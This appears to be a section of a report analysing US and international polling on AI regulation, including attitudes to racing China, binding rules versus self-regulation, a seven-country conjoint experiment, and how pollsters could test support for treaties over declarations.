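President Trump opposes slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. But Ortutay and Sanders note that leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI have called for a slowdown. Whether voters share Trump's view depends on how the pollster describes the trade-off.

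In late June 2024 the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,040 Americans. TIME reported that 75 per cent of Democrats and 75 per cent of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". The question described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, and mentioned no drawbacks. Someone whose main concern was beating China could have chosen it, so the result doesn't clearly show that respondents rejected a race.

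Another question in that survey dealt more directly with worldwide limits. Half of voters thought the United States should use its lead to enforce safety limits and tests that would keep every country from building powerful AI, while 23 per cent wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The first option is very different from a treaty, because the United States would impose the rules. Other countries might see little difference between that and the United States winning the race.

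The institute's 2026 results are similar. Voters preferred, by 69 per cent to 19, that the government focus on reviewing AI for safety rather than on helping American companies develop it quickly. Yet 71 per cent put keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's "strategic advantage" ahead of giving developers freedom to innovate. Neither question made respondents choose between caution and American superiority, and the answers are consistent if people think the two go together.

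In *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, Goddard (2026) quotes a September 2026 Politico finding that 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Even so, Americans were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. The large majorities for caution in the AI Policy Institute's surveys therefore seem to depend partly on respondents not having to weigh caution against falling behind.

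The 63 per cent also needs careful reading, because someone who agrees that something is possible when a pollster raises it may not be willing to give up much to prevent it. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, people could choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and only 16 per cent chose robots or AI, compared with 55 per cent for nuclear war and 22 per cent for an asteroid. This doesn't contradict the 63 per cent, since a person can think that AI might destroy humanity without ranking it among the most likely causes.

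When people rate goals separately, competition looks less important than control. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, though, 59 per cent thought competing with other countries was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Most respondents in that poll also supported an immediate pause, so a fair number must have held both views.

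A treaty is supposed to remove this dilemma. If China stopped too, and inspectors could verify it, slowing down wouldn't mean falling behind. Politico's split is therefore weak evidence against a treaty. Fear of China might make people want one, or it might convince them that China would cheat. To find out, a pollster would have to ask about a pause that both countries joined, and then ask about the same pause if it were unclear whether China was complying.

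### Who Americans would trust to run advanced AI

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey about institutions by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, of 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 72 per cent gave a score of at least six to the importance of American leadership in AI, and the same share did so for their concern about China leading. 78 per cent supported monitoring the most capable systems.

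RAND then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The options included the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership and a multinational partnership. Of those who chose a substantive option, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues conclude that many Americans see AI as a national contest and still trust international bodies to oversee it.

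However, more people chose "none of the above" than a multinational partnership or any other single answer. Sargent and colleagues treat this answer as having no opinion, and for many people it probably was, but it could equally mean "I trust none of these". Counting public-private partnerships as well could overstate support for international cooperation, because a partnership between the US government and an AI company needn't involve any other country. An international organisation that operates powerful AI is also different from a treaty that limits it, so someone who wants superintelligence banned would have had good reason to choose "none of the above".

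Sargent and colleagues estimated what predicted each choice, holding the other answers, age, income and sex constant. Each extra point of support for monitoring went with about 23 per cent higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". Each extra point of concern about China went with about 14 per cent higher odds of choosing the US government and about 11 per cent higher odds of choosing private firms, but was not significantly associated with choosing multinational partnerships. Worry about China therefore seems to draw people towards American institutions without turning them against international ones. These are correlations from one survey, but they suggest that campaigners for a treaty would do better to stress the need for oversight than the danger of a Chinese lead.

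All of these polls surveyed Americans, except for ControlAI's British one. Jungherr and colleagues and the Prague researchers surveyed people in China, but about weapons. The lack of Chinese polling on a treaty is a large gap, because much of the American debate is about whether China would accept limits and keep to them. A poll there could at least show whether the Chinese public is as worried about superintelligence as Americans are, or cares as much about winning. The results would be hard to interpret, since respondents may be reluctant to contradict their government's policy. A majority for a treaty would also put less pressure on Beijing than the same majority would on Washington.

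## Do people want binding rules rather than voluntary commitments?

Campaigners who say that the public wants binding rules on AI may mean that people want some rules instead of none, laws instead of self-regulation by companies, or a treaty between states instead of a declaration with no legal force. These are separate preferences, since somebody who thinks AI needs rules might be happy for companies to write them, and somebody who wants Congress to regulate OpenAI might not care whether the United States signs a treaty. There is plenty of evidence that people want rules and a fair amount that Americans want laws, but very little about treaties.

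### Rules or no rules

Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Nine per cent wanted AI to develop as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules, and 11 per cent were unsure. The question is better than most because it mentioned a drawback of rules. In the same survey, 79 per cent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59 per cent must have held both views.

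"Maintain" is an odd word, though, since the United States had few federal AI safety rules to maintain in 2025. Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind.

Support is just as lopsided when the alternative is no regulation at all. The AI Policy Institute found this nationally in its June 2026 survey, and its *New Polling* gives almost the same result for states with competitive Senate races, where 81 per cent preferred mandatory safeguards and 6 per cent preferred no regulation. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported another version of the question, which added approval by a government board before release, and the result was still 73 per cent to 7. But comparing rules with no regulation is a weak test, because most companies that resist a particular law offer some promises in its place.

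In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 67 per cent of Americans who had heard of chatbots such as ChatGPT worried more that the government would regulate chatbots too little than too much. When Pew asked about AI in general in August 2024, 58 per cent worried more about too little regulation and 21 per cent about too much. Government regulation usually means law, so these answers are somewhat better evidence than Gallup's that people want binding rules. In the 2024 survey, however, 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

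In early 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55 per cent trusted their own country, 53 per cent the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. Pew did not mention a treaty in any of these questions, and low trust in the two leading AI powers, like American fear of China, could be a reason to support one or to oppose one.

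### Law or company self-regulation

The 80 per cent in Gallup's survey includes people who want companies to write the rules. Gallup also asked who should create them, and 54 per cent chose the US government, 53 per cent wanted companies to agree on a shared set and 16 per cent would let each company make its own. The first two shares add up to 107 per cent, so at least 7 per cent chose both and apparently see no conflict between a law and an industry code.

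The results are clearer when people have to choose. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute described two ways of reviewing the most advanced models. In one, companies "could choose to let the federal government test" a model before release, and in the other they would have to submit it. Sixty-five per cent preferred the requirement, 22 per cent preferred the voluntary version and 14 per cent were unsure. Of these polls, this one comes closest to isolating legal force, because both versions involve government review before release and differ mainly in whether companies can refuse. Democrats (70 per cent) and Republicans (62 per cent) both preferred the requirement, but only 50 per cent of voters under 35 did.

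Earlier in the same survey, 59 per cent of voters supported the government's existing testing in cooperation with AI companies. That question offered no compulsory alternative, so the result does not show that voters prefer voluntary testing. At least 24 per cent must have both supported the cooperative testing and preferred compulsory review.

The AI Policy Institute's best-known result on self-regulation is older and harder to interpret. In early June 2024, the institute surveyed 1,481 voters for *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*. It described four approaches, ranging from a pause on AI to letting companies develop it freely. Eighty per cent preferred mandatory safety measures, with a government board certifying each new model before its release. The institute compared this with the 24 per cent who preferred that companies regulate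 themselves and face prosecution if their models are used for illegal activity.

Those two figures add up to 104 per cent, so they can't be answers to a single either-or question. They may come from different pairings of the options, as in the institute's 2026 survey. Besides being legally binding, the mandatory option was meant to stop people from using AI to build bioweapons and launch cyberattacks, and some respondents may have chosen it for that reason. Self-regulation backed by prosecution also isn't purely voluntary. The same survey asked a simpler question that is more useful here. Eighty per cent supported a law requiring the leading laboratories to protect their models from theft, and 4 per cent opposed it.

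More recent polls had similar results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 86 per cent of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it. "Requiring" implies that companies couldn't opt out. But the published description doesn't mention a law, a regulator or a penalty, so respondents could have imagined an industry body that expels members who fail its tests. The word "independent" may also have raised support, since 72 per cent of people in Gallup's survey wanted independent experts to test AI systems and 48 per cent wanted the government to do it.

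Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) gives stronger evidence that people want binding rules. Of 1,690 adults, 80 per cent supported giving the federal government the authority to block a risky AI system, which would work only if companies had to obey. According to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74 per cent of voters in a survey for a Harvard research centre wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

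Distrust of AI companies is a poorer guide to what people want, because it doesn't always come with support for regulation. In the Quinnipiac survey, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Verasight's, 43 per cent thought that rules drafted by the industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9 per cent thought they were designed mainly to protect the public. IAPP's *Poll* (2023) reports that in an AI Policy Institute survey in August 2023, 82 per cent of voters didn't trust technology leaders to handle regulation on their own, but only 56 per cent supported federal regulation. At least a quarter therefore distrusted the companies without supporting federal rules, perhaps because they distrusted the government too.

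People can want the government to have the power to regulate AI while doubting that the current administration will use it well. By February 2026 Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI, according to the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). This was presumably because Donald Trump was president. Four months later, Democrats were still more supportive than Republicans of compulsory federal review.

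### An experiment in seven countries

All of these surveys of laws and self-regulation are American. The best international evidence comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), which surveyed 14,239 people from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents first rated their agreement that AI requires regulation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 5.28 overall, and country averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

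The main part of the survey was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal for regulating AI aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation, was written by either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents saw nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, after a short account of the benefits and risks in each area.

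A German might have to choose between a safety proposal written by companies at the national level and an innovation proposal written by governments at the international level. If she picks the first, she may care about safety, trust companies or dislike international rules, and we can't tell which from her choice alone. But the features were mixed at random, so safety proposals came from companies as often as from governments and were national as often as international. These other features balance out over about 128,000 pairs, so if people choose safety proposals more often than innovation proposals, safety must be the reason.

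When choosing between two proposals, people favoured safety over innovation by 12 percentage points, picking safety proposals about 56 per cent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 per cent. These figures understate the preference for safety, because in about 43 per cent of pairs both proposals had the same purpose and people could not choose one purpose over the other. In the remaining pairs, people chose safety over innovation by roughly 61 to 39.

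People preferred rules written by governments to rules written by companies by only about 3 points, and international rules to national ones by about the same margin. That is about a quarter of the gap for safety. People chose whichever proposal was listed first 56 per cent of the time, so its position on the screen mattered about four times as much as whether the rules were international. This doesn't bias the results, because every feature appeared equally often in both positions. Lundgren and Tallberg's figures imply an average rating of about 4.8 out of 7 for the most popular combination, safety rules written by governments at the international level, and 4.5 for the least popular. Most people seem willing to accept a wide range of rules, including ones written by companies.

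The averages also hide large differences between countries. The table gives the gap in percentage points, and brackets mark gaps small enough to be due to chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Governments over companies | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | (1.3) | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | (3.0) | (1.6) | 5.4 |
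| South Africa | 14.2 | (−3.0) | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | (0.4) |

Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by companies, so we can't assume that other countries share the American preference for government rules. In the last column, people in five countries preferred international rules to national ones, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. A treaty on advanced AI would achieve little without the United States and China, where the public gives governments the least encouragement to negotiate one.

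The preference for international rules was stronger for warfare, at 5 points, than for policing or the workplace, at about 2. This makes sense, since one country's weapons threaten its neighbours. The introduction to the warfare questions described autonomous weapons without using the term, so the result is mildly good news for campaigners against them. Even on warfare, however, Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules, and Americans had no significant preference.

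Thirty-nine per cent of respondents failed a demanding test of whether they were reading the questions. The preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed, so careless answers probably made the preferences look weaker than they are. The preference for international rules was about 3 points stronger in whichever area people saw last than in the one they saw first. That difference is as large as the average preference, which suggests that many people don't hold a settled view.

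### Why "international" does not mean "binding"

Respondents in the experiment read that international rules were "agreed internationally by many countries", which could describe either a treaty or a voluntary commitment such as the American-led declaration on military AI. Half of the international proposals came from technology firms as private self-regulation, so they couldn't have been treaties.

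Lundgren and Tallberg write that the most popular combination closely matches both the EU's AI Act and the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The AI Act is legally binding, whereas the OECD principles are voluntary. Because the experiment counts the two as the same choice, it can't show which one people prefer.

Some respondents who wanted binding rules may even have chosen the national option for that reason, since most people know that courts and police enforce their own country's laws and may suspect that international agreements lack such enforcement. The preference for governments over companies is better evidence that people want laws, but it isn't conclusive, because governments also publish voluntary guidelines.

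One of the survey's opening questions comes closer to the issue of binding rules. It asked whether people's country should work with others on global problems even if this reduced its sovereignty, as a binding treaty does. Those who agreed preferred international rules on AI, while those who disagreed had almost no preference. Much of the support for international rules may therefore come from people who already favour international cooperation.

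### A treaty or a declaration

The main polls haven't asked the public to choose between a binding agreement and a non-binding one, the issue that has divided governments at the UN talks. YouGov's 2019 question about working towards a ban, the University of Maryland's question about a treaty and the AI Policy Institute's question about shared standards each offered one proposal to accept or reject. RAND asked who should run advanced AI, not what kind of agreement should limit it. We therefore can't tell whether the 74 per cent of Americans who backed the Maryland treaty would have been just as satisfied with a non-binding declaration or would have thought it worthless.

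A useful question would keep the content of the agreement the same and change only its legal force. One randomly chosen group might read that countries would sign a treaty against weapons that select human targets, and that breaking it would violate international law. Another group would read that countries would make the same promise in a political declaration, which they could abandon without breaking any law. Both versions need to explain the legal consequences because few respondents will know how a treaty differs from a political declaration. Pollsters could ask in the same way about confidence-building measures, such as states telling each other how they test their weapons.

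If a survey offered a treaty and a declaration that were otherwise identical, more respondents would probably choose the treaty, because legal force makes the same promise sound better. But governments rarely get that choice. A declaration is quicker to agree and may attract powerful states that would refuse a treaty, so the survey should also ask respondents to weigh legal force against membership, for example by offering a treaty without the United States and Russia or a declaration that both had signed. It should vary the inspections too, since people who expect cheating may care more about catching it than about whether the promise is legally binding. Respondents should also be able to choose a declaration now and a treaty later, since some will want both.

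In a similar experiment published in 2013, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve asked people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States about climate agreements. Respondents preferred agreements that cost less and included more countries, and a small penalty for countries that missed their targets increased support. If attitudes to AI are similar, some enforcement and broad membership would each make an agreement more popular, but governments may not be able to get both in an agreement on autonomous weapons.
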